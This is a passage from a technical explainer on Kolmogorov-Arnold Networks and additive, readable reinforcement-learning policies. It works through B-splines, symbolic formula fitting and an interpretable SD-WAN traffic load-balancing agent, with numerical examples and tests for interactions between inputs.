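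The fixed function, SiLU, is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The functions B₁, B₂ and so on are B-splines, which are bumps evenly spaced along a grid, and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on set their heights. These coefficients are close to zero at the start of training, so each curve begins as roughly a scaled SiLU and changes shape as training proceeds.

The simplest B-splines are triangles. Take a curve for queue A with triangles centred on 0, 2, 4 and 6 jobs, each of which rises from 0 to 1 over two jobs and falls back to 0 over the next two. Let their coefficients be 0.5, 0.2, −0.6 and −1.0. At three jobs, halfway between 2 and 4, the two neighbouring triangles both have height 0.5 and the others are zero:

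spline(3) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.2

SiLU at 3 is 2.86, so with w_b = −0.1 and w_s = 1, the curve's value at three jobs is −0.29 − 0.2 = −0.49. At five jobs, the same calculation gives −0.50 − 0.8 = −1.30. If queue B has the same curve with its sign reversed, the score for server A in state (3, 5) is −0.49 + 1.30 = 0.81, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 69%.

Each coefficient affects the curve only near its own bump. If training lowers the third coefficient from −0.6 to −0.8, the value at three jobs falls by 0.1 and the value at one job stays the same. Liu and colleagues usually use cubic B-splines, whose bumps are smooth and span four grid intervals. Halfway between two grid points, a cubic spline mixes four coefficients with weights of 1/48, 23/48, 23/48 and 1/48.

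The grid covers only a limited range, which matters for a policy that may meet unusual states. In the example, the last triangle has fallen to zero by eight jobs. At ten jobs only the SiLU part remains, and the curve's value is −1.0, compared with −1.6 at six jobs. The dispatcher would therefore penalize a queue of ten less than a queue of six, although nothing in its training supports this. Liu and colleagues move the grid during training to cover the values that arrive, but this cannot help with values that first appear after training.

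A cubic curve on a grid of five intervals has eight coefficients and two weights. A one-layer KAN with ten inputs and one output has ten such curves, so it needs only 100 parameters. Apart from the SiLU part, it is the kind of spline model that Hastie and Tibshirani described, but trained by gradient descent instead of backfitting.

### Why the theorem does not separate the inputs

KANs take their name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Every continuous function of n inputs on a bounded region has the form

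f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qn(xₙ) ), summed over q = 1 to 2n + 1

where every Φ and every φ is a continuous function of a single number. This is a KAN with two layers. For ten inputs it has 210 inner curves, which feed 21 sums, and 21 outer curves.

It is easy to conclude that any policy splits into one contribution per input, since the formula contains only one-input functions and addition. The conclusion is wrong because each outer function acts on a sum to which all the inputs have already contributed. The product of two inputs shows the difference:

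x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

A KAN can compute the product x₁x₂ with the inner curves x₁, x₂, x₁ and −x₂. The first two add up to u = x₁ + x₂, and the last two add up to v = x₁ − x₂. The outer curves are u²/4 and −v²/4, and their sum is the output. In state (2, 3), u is 5 and v is −1, so the output is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6.

Although every function here takes one number, the output of 6 cannot be split into a part from x₁ and a part from x₂. Squaring 5 gives 4 + 9 + 12, where 4 comes from x₁ alone, 9 from x₂ alone and 12 from both. Squaring −1 gives 4 + 9 − 12. Subtracting one square from the other cancels the 4 and the 9, so the entire output comes from the terms that depend on both inputs.

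No other curves could make the product additive, because this 6 is the pair term from the previous section, and an additive model has no pair terms.

Only a one-layer KAN is additive by construction. A deeper one may be additive if its outer curves turn out to be straight lines. In an intermediate case, the first layer forms a single sum and one outer curve is applied to it. That curve acts as an output function, so the sum is an additive score. The product of two positive inputs has this form, since x₁x₂ = exp(log x₁ + log x₂), so each input has an exact contribution to the logarithm of the output.

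The two ways of writing the product also show that deeper KANs can represent the same function with different inner curves, in this case straight lines or logarithms. The curves an operator inspects may therefore be an accident of training. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) stress in *Symbolic-KAN* that the theorem guarantees only that suitable functions exist, not how to construct them. They add that a deep KAN, written out in full, can be as hard to interpret as an MLP.

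The theorem's functions may be fractal, so machine learning researchers long regarded it as useless in practice. Liu and colleagues argue that most functions of practical interest are smooth and have a simple structure, and that extra layers can keep the curves smooth. They prove that if a smooth representation exists, the worst error of a cubic KAN shrinks at least as fast as the fourth power of the grid spacing, so doubling the number of intervals cuts the bound on the error to a sixteenth.

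The theorem does not guarantee that an additive policy can express the best rule, because it relies on an outer layer that mixes the inputs' contributions so they can no longer be separated. A finer grid brings a one-layer KAN closer to the best additive rule, but if the best rule multiplies two inputs, some error remains however fine the grid is. Singh and colleagues can claim to show the "contribution of each input" because their actor has one layer, not because of the theorem.

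### Replacing a curve with a formula

Once a KAN is trained, researchers often replace its curves with formulas, as Singh and colleagues did to obtain equations for their traffic agent. In the usual procedure, training includes a penalty that shrinks unimportant curves, and the software prunes the weakest parts of the network and retrains the rest. It then samples points from each remaining curve and tries a list of candidate functions g, such as sin, exp, log and powers. For each candidate it uses regression to find the constants in

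a × g(bx + c) + d

that come closest to the curve. The best match replaces the curve, and a last round of training refits the constants.

Several candidate formulas may fit a learned curve almost equally well. Suppose the curve follows eˣ between 0 and 1. The parabola 0.839x² + 0.851x + 1.013 stays within about 0.015 of it there, so a little noise in training could decide which formula the software selects. At x = 3, the parabola gives 11.1 and the exponential gives 20.1. Either formula could badly mislead an operator who reads it as the agent's rule for longer queues.

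In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) measured how fragile the step is. They trained KANs on ten physics equations with known answers, using a list of 25 candidates, and varied the random seed, the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. For one equation, the usual procedure's mean squared error averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210.

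Their alternative tests each candidate inside the network by inserting it in place of one curve, briefly retraining the whole network and recording the error. It then restores the network's old state before trying the next candidate. For the equation just mentioned, the average error fell to 0.74. In the best case, the median error across the settings fell by 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.021. In the weakest case, the best procedure reduced the median by 14%, which was not statistically significant. Versions of the new procedure came first on seven of the ten equations. With 100 training steps per candidate, the new procedure needs 2,500 steps for every curve it replaces.

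These networks had a hidden layer, where an error in one formula distorts the values that reach later curves. In a one-layer KAN, the total error is just the sum of the formulas' errors, so if ten formulas each stay within 0.01 of their curves, the score moves by at most 0.1. Choosing between near-identical formulas remains a problem at any depth, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that different formulas can be indistinguishable on a bounded range. They judged the procedures mainly by prediction error, but a low error does not show that a formula has the right form.

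Some curves have no short formula. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) define symbolic fidelity as the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match within a set tolerance. They compared standard KANs with their own variant, S2KAN, which mixes elementary functions with splines from the start and uses a penalty on model size to switch off terms during training. The table gives median results on four real data sets, counting a formula as a match if it explains at least 99% of the curve's variance.

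| Data set | Model | Test R² | Curves matched by one function | Curves matched by up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | KAN | 0.911 | 14% | 60% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 33% | 91% |
| Concrete strength | KAN | 0.915 | 26% | 83% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 82% | 94% |
| Power plant output | KAN | 0.932 | 13% | 75% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 50% | 93% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 0.696 | 3% | 34% |
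| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 25% | 66% |

When Bagrow and Bongard required a single function to explain 99.99% of the variance, the median for standard KANs was zero on three of the data sets and about 10% on the fourth. The comparison somewhat favours S2KAN, because the functions used for scoring can overlap with those it was trained on. But on the concrete data set, S2KAN's curves also seem more sensible. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the standard KAN predicted a clear loss of strength at some age for 64% of recipes, compared with 9% for S2KAN. The standard KAN still had the lower test error.

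Faroughi and colleagues also select formulas during training, but each of their units applies its function to a learned combination of inputs. A formula such as sin(0.7x₁ + 0.2x₂) is short and readable, but it doesn't give x₁ and x₂ separate contributions. Readers can understand an additive policy from its plotted curves, without formulas, and replacing a curve with a formula that only resembles it changes the policy slightly.

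### How much experience a KAN needs

Experience is hard to gather in reinforcement learning, particularly on a live network. In *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026) examined whether KANs need less experience than MLPs. They trained agents with PPO on small standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with ten random seeds and up to 6,000 episodes per run. Both the actor and the critic were KANs in one group and MLPs in the other.

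The KAN agents reached similar performance with about 40% fewer samples. Their average advantage in reward peaked at 41.6% after 2,250 episodes and narrowed to 7.5% by the end. This advantage varied widely between tasks. Adding random noise to the rewards during training did not change the overall pattern.

In a separate test on 27 physics equations, the KANs were more accurate than the MLPs once they had about 50 training examples. At 50 examples, the average error relative to the spread of the correct values was 0.163 for the best KANs and 0.200 for the best MLPs. At 1,000 examples, the errors were 0.060 and 0.127. Riehl and colleagues suggest that KANs benefit when a task has few inputs and smooth relationships. They also cite contrary evidence, including a comparison in which MLPs with learnable activations did better than KANs on a few hundred examples.

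All the KANs in the control experiments had at least one hidden layer, so none was additive by construction. A one-layer actor might learn even faster because it has fewer parameters, but it may be unable to represent a good policy for some of these tasks. For deployment, Riehl and colleagues propose training a KAN while samples are scarce, then teaching an MLP that needs less compute to imitate it. This would preserve the KAN's sample efficiency but lose its readable curves.

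## A load-balancing policy that can be read input by input

The traffic agent of Singh and colleagues has no hidden layer, so each of its curves connects one measurement directly to the action. The agent divides traffic between a 6 megabit-per-second (Mbps) MPLS link, which is a private line from a carrier, and an ordinary 15 Mbps Internet link. MPLS, or multiprotocol label switching, is a technique that carriers use to steer packets along chosen paths. Many companies connect their offices with both kinds of link and let central software choose between them, an arrangement called a software-defined wide area network (SD-WAN).

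### The network and its hidden traffic

Singh and colleagues trained and tested the agent in ns-3, a simulator that follows individual packets. When packets reach a link faster than it can send them, a queue forms, and a full queue drops new arrivals. TCP, the protocol behind most downloads, then resends the lost packets and slows down. A model that tracks only average load would miss these effects.

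The agent assigns flows, which are streams of related packets, such as a phone call or a file download. Background traffic also occupies the links. The agent does not control this traffic and can only infer it from effects such as packet loss.

The simple rule that Singh and colleagues use as a baseline fails with this hidden traffic because it places flows in proportion to link capacities. MPLS has 6 of the 21 Mbps, so it gets 29% of the flows. Suppose the company needs 8 Mbps and background traffic takes 10 of the Internet link's 15 Mbps. The rule sends 5.7 Mbps to the Internet link, which has only 5 Mbps free, and leaves 3.7 Mbps of the MPLS link unused. An even split would fit on both links. The baseline corrects its ratio with every new flow, so it adjusts to changes in the company's own traffic, but it cannot react to background traffic.

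### Ten inputs, one action and two rewards

At each step the agent receives ten measurements and returns one number, a, between −1 and 1. A higher number puts a larger share of the flows on MPLS. The actor consists of ten curves, one per measurement, and PPO trains it together with an MLP critic.

Singh and colleagues trained agents with two different rewards. One depends on throughput utility, the average over all n flows of how much of its required rate each flow gets:

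utility = (1/n) × Σ min(1, rate that flow k gets / rate that flow k needs)

The "max" printed in the paper's formula should be "min". With "max", a flow that gets half its rate would count as 1, just like a flow that gets all of it, and the average could never fall below 1. But Singh and colleagues report how often the utility exceeds 0.8, which would always happen with "max".

The other reward mainly penalises packet loss. It can favour different decisions because utility weights every flow equally, while loss weights every packet equally. Suppose a phone call needs 0.1 Mbps, a download needs 1.9 Mbps, and the network fails to deliver 0.1 Mbps of the total. The loss is 5% whichever flow the missing traffic belongs to. The utility is 0.97 if it belongs to the download, but only 0.5 if it belongs to the call, because the call then gets nothing.

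### The equation for the loss reward

After training, Singh and colleagues replaced the learned curves with formulas, the step that the previous section described. For the loss reward they obtained

a = 1.9 − 1.1(2Δλ/3 + 1)² − 2λᵢ/5 + 10dᵢ/3 + uᵢ/10

The subscript i refers to the Internet link, and dᵢ is the fraction of packets lost on that link. The symbol λ stands for load, so λᵢ is the load on the Internet link and Δλ is a difference in load. In network engineering, u usually means utilisation, the fraction of a link's capacity in use. The other six inputs have no term, so under this equation they do not affect the action.

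The equation is additive because each input appears in only one term. The squared term also depends on a single input, though it looks more complicated than the others. It is a parabola that the fitting software stretched and shifted to match the learned curve.

Take a state with Δλ = 0.3, λᵢ = 0.5, dᵢ = 0.05 and uᵢ = 0.8, and let the reference be the state in which all four are zero. The squared term is then −1.1, so the reference score is 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8. The contributions are:

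| Input | Value | Term at zero | Term in this state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load difference, Δλ | 0.3 | −1.10 | −1.58 | −0.48 |
| Internet load, λᵢ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Internet loss, dᵢ | 0.05 | 0 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Internet utilisation, uᵢ | 0.8 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Added to 0.8, they give a score of about 0.36. This puts about 46% of the flows on MPLS, the figure that results from multiplying the MPLS capacity by 1 + a and the Internet capacity by 1 − a:

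MPLS share = 6 × 1.36 / (6 × 1.36 + 15 × 0.64) = 0.46

With this weighting, an action of 0 reproduces the baseline's 29%, and the reference score of 0.8 corresponds to 78%. An operator can explain why the agent is using MPLS more than expected from its capacity but less than it would in the zero state. The load difference accounts for most of the reduction, and the 5% loss on the Internet link offsets about a third of the load difference's effect.

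The operator can also use the equation to predict how the agent would act in states that have not occurred. If Internet loss doubled to 10%, the score would rise by another 0.17, whatever the other inputs were. With the other inputs at their current values, it would reach 0.53, which puts 57% of the flows on MPLS. To find what would return the agent to the capacity split, the operator solves for one term at a time. A load difference of about 0.5 would restore that split.

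These contributions depend on using the zero state as the reference, and a network may never be in that state. An operator who wants to know why today differs from a normal day needs contributions measured from one. Suppose that on an ordinary afternoon Δλ is 0.2, λᵢ is 0.5, dᵢ is 0.02 and uᵢ is 0.7, which gives a score of 0.42. Relative to that afternoon, the load difference contributes −0.17, Internet loss +0.10, utilisation +0.01 and Internet load 0. The score is still 0.36, but loss now offsets more than half of the load difference's effect.

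### Large coefficients and small contributions

An input's contribution to the score depends on its value as well as its coefficient. Packet loss, dᵢ, has the largest coefficient, at 10/3, compared with 2/5 for Internet load and 1/10 for utilisation. But loss reached only about 0.15 in the simulation, so its term never added more than about 0.5 to the score. Its coefficient is 33 times that of utilisation, yet in the state above its contribution is only twice as large.

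The size of a coefficient also depends on the unit of its input. If loss were measured in per cent instead of as a fraction, its coefficient would be 1/30, the smallest in the equation, but the policy would be the same. Contributions don't depend on the unit, because each one is a coefficient multiplied by a change measured in the same unit.

The load difference affects the score nonlinearly, so no single coefficient describes its effect. A small increase lowers the score by 1.47 per unit near Δλ = 0 and by 1.76 per unit near Δλ = 0.3. A change from 0 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.48, while a change from 0 to −0.3 raises it by 0.40. This bend is easier to see in the plotted curve than in the formula's constants, 1.1 and 2/3.

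Higher loss or utilisation on the Internet link moves flows to MPLS, as an engineer would expect. The Internet load term has the opposite sign, so on its own it sends more flows to the Internet link as that link's load rises. This need not be a mistake, because the load inputs overlap and one load term can compensate for another. But an operator should be wary of explaining a decision by the Internet load term alone.

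The printed constants have few digits, which limits the precision of hand calculations with the equation. If 1.9 were rounded from 1.94, the score in the worked state would be 0.04 higher and about two more flows in every hundred would go to MPLS. That difference hardly matters for explaining the policy, but it could matter to an engineer who wants to deploy the equation and compares it with the original network.

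### From the score to the flows

The contributions add up exactly in the score, but the operator sees how flows are split, and the same contribution can change that split by different amounts. In the worked state, the 0.17 from Internet loss raises the MPLS share by 9 percentage points, from 37% to 46%. Added to the zero state's score of 0.8, the same 0.17 raises the share by 18 points, from 78% to 96%. The share rises more steeply at high scores because the Internet link's weight is already small there, so the same increase in score shrinks it by a larger proportion.

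Because the action is limited to a fixed range, an input can contribute to the score without affecting the action. If the load difference in the worked state changes from 0.3 to −0.3 and the other inputs stay the same, the formula gives 1.24. This is above the limit of 1, so the action is 1 and all flows go to MPLS. Internet loss contributes 0.17 to that score, but without it the formula would give 1.08 and the action would still be 1. If Δλ, λᵢ and uᵢ are all zero, a loss of 6% reaches the limit, and any further loss has no effect.

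An explanation for network staff should therefore show the contributions to the score, the resulting share of flows, and a warning when the action is at a limit. In the last example, staff who saw only the four contributions could wrongly conclude that fixing the Internet loss would bring some flows back to that link.

### Shorter equations from the MLP

Singh and colleagues also extracted equations from an ordinary MLP policy using deep symbolic regression, a search in which a neural network writes candidate formulas symbol by symbol and learns from those that fit best. This is a form of distillation because the formulas have to reproduce the MLP's actions.

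The equations are shorter than those from the KAN, but they contain a quotient and an exponential that mix inputs, so each input's contribution again depends on the order in which the inputs change. For example, the invented term 0.2 × load / (1 − utilisation) rises by 0.5 when load rises from 0 to 0.5 and utilisation rises from 0 to 0.8. Load accounts for 0.1 of this increase if it changes first and for all of it if it changes second.

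The equation adds another term to the exponential of a sum, so taking the logarithm of the output doesn't make it additive. If the exponential were the whole equation, the logarithm would be additive, and the exponential would be less of an obstacle.

The distilled equations also have counterintuitive loss terms, since an engineer would expect loss on a link to drive flows away from it. The MLP may respond to loss as these terms describe in some states. The terms may also be a product of the search, which selects formulas by overall fit, and loss is usually so small that an odd term barely reduces accuracy. The two cases need different remedies, and an engineer could tell them apart by changing only the MLP's loss input and watching its action.

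Such a test is harder to summarise for a formula that mixes inputs. In the KAN equation, Internet loss has a positive sign in every state, so checking the sign once is enough. In a quotient, the size of one input's effect can depend on another input, and the effect can even reverse if the denominator changes sign. The engineer then has to report the states in which the odd behaviour appears.

If the operator deploys the distilled equation instead of the MLP, the counterintuitive terms help determine how the network handles loss.

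### Rewards and network performance

Singh and colleagues evaluated each policy over 100 episodes, or 5,000 steps. Both rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives means and standard deviations, along with the paper's rating of how interpretable each policy is.

| Policy | Interpretability rating | Utility reward | Loss reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | low | −6.28 ± 1.79 | −13.13 ± 3.49 |
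| One-layer KAN | medium | −6.27 ± 1.66 | −13.28 ± 3.13 |
| Equation from the KAN | high | −6.31 ± 1.65 | −13.56 ± 3.37 |
| Equation from the MLP | mostly high | −6.29 ± 1.80 | −13.35 ± 3.28 |

On the utility reward, the four policies are practically equal. The largest gap between means is about 0.04, while the results of a single policy typically vary by more than 1.6. On the loss reward, the KAN scores about 1% worse than the MLP, and its equation about 3% worse. If the spreads measure variation between episodes, the gap of 0.43 between the MLP and the KAN equation is slightly smaller than its standard error of 0.49, so chance could easily have produced it. A comparison on identical traffic could detect smaller differences, since every policy would face the same bursts.

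On this task, then, the additive form reduces the reward little or not at all. This is useful to know because the best way of dividing the flows might not have been close to a sum of curves. But two policies can earn the same reward while making different decisions, for example by losing the same total number of packets at different moments, so the KAN's curves can't be taken as an explanation of what the MLP does.

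The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements. The step from "medium" to "high" may not reflect a gain in understanding, since an operator could already read the KAN's ten curves. The equation is mainly more compact, because it drops the inputs that matter little.

Singh and colleagues compared the policies with the capacity-proportional baseline on throughput, loss and delay. The best policies lost no packets in around 30% of steps, compared with 22% for the baseline. Their throughput utility reached 0.8 in 20% more cases than the baseline's. The researchers report that loss typically fell by 0.01 or more, which saves around 100 packets per step in most scenarios. Fewer lost packets also mean fewer retransmissions, so TCP slows down less often. The extracted equations stayed close to the networks they came from and also beat the baseline.

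Even the best policies lost packets in about 70% of steps. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because no way of dividing the flows can prevent it when total traffic exceeds the combined capacity of the two links.

The results for delay were more mixed. The MLP trained on the loss reward had lower delay than the baseline in 80–90% of cases and slightly higher delay in the rest. Singh and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the queues, which were the same size on both links but emptied more slowly on the MPLS link. If each queue held 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, a packet at the back would wait 0.2 seconds on the MPLS link and 0.08 seconds on the Internet link. A policy that relies heavily on MPLS to avoid loss therefore makes packets wait longer.

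Shortening the MPLS queue to the bandwidth-delay product, the amount of data a link can carry during one round trip, eliminated the problem. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, this would be 25 packets for a 6 Mbps link. The agent's behaviour was consistent with its reward, which depended mainly on loss. The KAN equation for that reward fits this explanation, since it has terms for load, loss and utilisation but none for delay.

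The baseline is easy to beat because it cannot react to background traffic. A hand-written rule that moves flows off a link as its loss or utilisation rises would be a more demanding baseline. The extracted equation is simple enough that an experienced engineer might have written something similar, so only a direct comparison with such a rule could show what the training added.

### Open questions about the curves

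All the results come from one simulated network with two links. Bista, Singh and colleagues write in *Safety-Aware Multi-Class QoS Control in SD-WAN via Ensemble-Based Neural CBFs* that a two-path layout captures the structure of most SD-WAN branch offices. But link capacities, queue sizes and background traffic vary from site to site, and the constants in the equation may depend on all of them. With three links, the policy would need more than one score, and an operator would have to compare the curves for different links. Singh and colleagues leave more complex problems to future work.

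They also did not test whether training with a different random seed produces the same curves. The spreads in the results table show only how much rewards vary, and two runs can earn the same reward with different curves. Radenovic and colleagues found such differences in neural additive models, and plotting the centred curves from ten trained actors together would reveal any here. If the load difference curve kept its shape across runs but the Internet load term changed sign, only the load difference curve would be a good basis for an explanation.

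The square in the loss equation could also be an artifact of the formula fitting. Over the range from −0.3 to 0.3, a straight line that falls by 1.47 per unit stays within 0.05 of the parabola's contribution. An operator could use the line to understand everyday decisions, but at Δλ = 1 the line gives −1.47, while the parabola gives −1.96.

Nobody has yet shown that the equations help network operators, and Singh and colleagues did not ask operators to use them. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of engineers the equation and another group the MLP with Shapley values, then asking both to predict how the agent would divide the flows in new states. They could also hide a fault in the policy, such as a wrong sign on the loss term, and measure how long each group takes to find it. The group with the four-term equation seems likely to do well, but engineers who have to square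 a number and watch for the limits might still misjudge the action.

### Later work on one-layer actors and traffic control

The paper has since appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 IEEE conference, according to Riehl and colleagues. Their overview of KANs in reinforcement learning includes no other load-balancing policy. The closest work is a 2025 thesis by Michele Antonio D'Alto at KTH in Stockholm, which used PPO to train KAN agents for a radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones. Riehl and colleagues report that the agents matched MLPs with far fewer parameters and that D'Alto converted them into sparse formulas. This makes it more plausible that compact policies suffice for some network tasks, but it doesn't show whether the traffic agent's curves are reliable.

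According to the overview, replacing MLPs with KANs in the actor and critic could make learning less efficient in *KAN-Dreamer*, a study of agents that learn a model of their environment. Singh and colleagues replaced only the actor's MLP.

*KANELÉ* (2025) tests the same combination of a one-layer KAN actor, an MLP critic and PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The actor turns 17 measurements into 6 actions. Over five random seeds with a million steps each, it reached an average return of 2,338.9, compared with 1,676.4 for an MLP actor with about five times as many parameters. So an actor without a hidden layer can compete with an MLP on a task much more complex than dividing flows between two links.

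The purpose of that work was speed on specialised chips, and its experiment on the runner includes no interpretation of the curves. The runner would have 102 curves, 17 for each of its six actions. Ten curves fit on one page, but an operator of the runner would have to follow six sums at once and see how the resulting movements work together. Each action would still split exactly into contributions, but these might not explain why the runner stays upright.

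The chip design could help with interpretation because it stores each curve as a lookup table with a limited number of entries. The deployed policy is therefore a set of tables and some additions, and an engineer could print the tables to have the exact policy on paper, without fitting any formulas. With 8-bit numbers the return was even higher, at 2,762.2, perhaps because the coarser curves overfit less.

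Singh later returned, with Bista and colleagues, to a simulated network with an MPLS path and an Internet path, this time with separate decisions for phone calls, video and all other traffic. The agent's actor is an ordinary feedforward network with two hidden layers of 256 units, not an additive model. The agent has 35 inputs and three actions, so an additive actor for the same task would need 105 curves.

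The new element is a safety filter between the actor and the network. Five neural networks predict how the proposed action would affect delay and loss, and the filter becomes more conservative when their predictions differ. If the action would push calls above 40 milliseconds of delay or 1% loss, or video above 60 milliseconds of delay or 3% loss, the filter searches nearby actions for a better one. It gives calls priority over video and leaves the remaining congestion to other traffic.

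At high load, the complete system kept both calls and video within their limits 73.5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a version without the filter. The filter changed about 35% of the actions at the start of training and about 15% at the end. The remaining corrections matter for interpretability because the network then receives a different action from the one the actor chose.

Suppose the actor had been additive and had proposed 0.36, as in the worked example, and the filter had raised this to 0.60. The input contributions would still add up to 0.36, but the other 0.24 would come from five networks that mix all the inputs. An accurate explanation would list this correction separately and name the limit that the filter predicted the original action would break. The operator could then tell the exactly explained part of the decision from the part that relies on a prediction.

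Both papers came out of SAFE, a research project that Singh coordinated, with Huawei and the network planning company QoS Design among the partners. The French research agency ANR's project page, *Controlling networks with safety bounded and interpretable machine learning* (2021), lists funding of 733,383 euros and a planned duration of 48 months from February 2022. In its summary, Singh argues that network control algorithms should have both safety bounds and a form that people can interpret. The KAN agent has a readable form but no safety filter, while the agent of Bista and colleagues has only the safety filter.

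## When the effect of one input depends on another

In the traffic agent's equation, a rise in Internet loss from 5% to 10% always adds 0.17 to the score. An engineer might want the increase to depend on the load on the MPLS link, because moving flows there avoids the loss if the link has room but only shifts the loss from one link to the other if it is full. An additive score cannot express that dependence.

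### A test with four states

A short calculation shows whether two inputs interact. Choose two values for each input, label them 0 and 1, and hold all other inputs fixed. Then compute

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For an additive function, the result is always zero because each curve value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the constants also cancel. For the product x₁x₂, the result is 1. Epidemiologists apply the same formula to pairs of risk factors, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls the result the interaction contrast.

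An engineer can run the test on any policy, including an MLP, by computing the policy's score in four states. A policy is additive only if the result is zero for every pair of inputs at all values, so a single zero is not enough. For the MLP unit from the first section, max(0, q₁ − q₂ − 1), the test gives 3 − 4 − 2 + 3 = 0 when q₁ is 4 or 5 and q₂ is 0 or 1, but 2 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −2 when q₁ is 0 or 5 and q₂ is 0 or 2.

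### Two alarms

An additive score with a threshold cannot represent some rules, however flexible its curves are. Suppose two alarms monitor the same link. The agent should call a technician when exactly one is on, because one of them is then probably faulty, but not when both are on or both are off.

Let s be an additive score of the two alarms, and let the agent call the technician when s exceeds a threshold t. The rule requires

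s(1,0) > t and s(0,1) > t

s(1,1) ≤ t and s(0,0) ≤ t

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives s(1,0) + s(0,1) > 2t, and adding those in the second gives s(1,1) + s(0,0) ≤ 2t. This is a contradiction, because the four-state test is zero for an additive score, which makes the two sums equal. If the agent calls when the score is below the threshold, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed. An additive score can therefore get at most three of the four states right.

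An output function that always rises with the score doesn't help, because it keeps the four scores in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about genes. A gene variant that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another does so on every scale of measurement.

An additive policy can't handle this reversal, but it can handle many milder interactions. One example is the rule "call only if both alarms are on". If 1 means a call and 0 means no call, the four-state test gives 1, so the action isn't additive. But the additive score a₁ + a₂, where each alarm counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, produces the rule exactly with a threshold of 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 produces "call if either alarm is on".

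The proof also assumes a single threshold and two actions. With two thresholds, an agent can follow the original rule by calling when a₁ + a₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With three actions, an agent can follow it by leaving the link alone when both alarms are off, calling a technician when one is on and shutting the link down when both are on. If c is the number of alarms that are on, the scores can be 0 for leaving the link alone, c − 0.5 for calling a technician and 2c − 2 for shutting the link down. All three scores are additive, and calling a technician has the highest score only when c is 1.

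### Servers that change speed

The dispatcher's servers have been equally fast in the examples so far. Suppose now that each server's speed μ, in jobs per second, varies because other programs share the machine. A new job that finds q jobs at a server then has an expected wait of (q + 1)/μ seconds, including its own service:

| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 job queued | 2 s | 1 s |
| 5 jobs queued | 6 s | 3 s |

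The four-state test gives 3 − 6 − 1 + 2 = −2, so the wait is not additive. Doubling the speed saves one second when the queue is short and three when it is long.

To choose the server with the shorter wait, however, the dispatcher only needs to know which wait is smaller, and taking logarithms preserves the order. The logarithm of the wait is log(q + 1) − log μ, so the score for server A can be

score = log(qB + 1) − log μB − log(qA + 1) + log μA

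This score is a sum of four curves. Suppose A has five jobs and speed 3, while B has two jobs and speed 1. The waits are 2 and 3 seconds, and the score is 1.10 − 0 − 1.79 + 1.10 = 0.41, so the new job goes to A. Relative to two empty servers with speed 1, B's queue contributes +1.10, B's speed 0, A's queue −1.79 and A's speed +1.10.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a version of the test that shows in advance whether logarithms will work. This version uses ratios instead of differences and computes f(1,1) × f(0,0) / (f(1,0) × f(0,1)), which equals 1 if there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale. For the waits in the table, the result is 3 × 2 / (6 × 1) = 1.

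Taking the logarithm doesn't help an additive policy that has to output the wait in seconds and has no output function. It also doesn't help a policy that has to divide jobs in inverse proportion to the waits if its output function only clamps the score. With a wait of 3 seconds at B, raising A's speed from 1 to 3 increases A's correct share from 0.33 to 0.60 when A has five jobs, but from 0.75 to 0.90 when A is empty, and no sum of curves can give both increases.

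A different output function removes the problem. The exponential of log(q + 1) − log μ is the wait, (q + 1)/μ. The logistic function turns the score of 0.41 into 0.60, A's share under the proportional rule.

In a slightly more realistic queueing model, an additive score may be unable to express even the correct choice of server. Suppose a job also takes d seconds to reach server A, so its total time is (q + 1)/μ + d. With one job queued at A, the total is 2 seconds at speed 1 with no delay, and 2.5 seconds at speed 2 with a delay of 1.5 seconds. With three jobs queued, the totals are 4 and 3.5 seconds. Changing the speed and delay therefore makes A worse in the first case and better in the second, but an additive score must move in the same direction in both. If B's total lies between A's two totals in each case, the policy will get at least one of the four choices wrong.

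*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* uses a general rule from measurement theory that some increasing transformation can remove an interaction if and only if the lines on the interaction plot do not cross. Non-crossing lines are enough when there are four states, but larger tables have to meet further conditions.

Costantino and colleagues used health records from the UK Biobank to test how often rescaling a trait removes an interaction. Across 32 traits, they found 188 interactions in which the effect of a person's polygenic score (a sum of many small genetic effects) differed between men and women. Taking the logarithm of the trait removed 23% of them, and the best of a range of power transformations removed 46%. The interaction for height disappeared on the log scale, which suggests that genes change height by a percentage rather than a fixed number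 of centimetres.

Additivity therefore depends on the choice of inputs and on the output function. An engineer could make both policies additive by giving the alarm policy an input that is 1 when the alarms disagree and giving the dispatcher the calculated waits. But the dispatcher's contribution would then be for the wait at A as a whole, and an operator who wanted to know whether the queue or the speed was responsible would have to split it again.

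### Terms for pairs of inputs

If no convenient choice of inputs removes an interaction, the model can include terms that take two inputs:

score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

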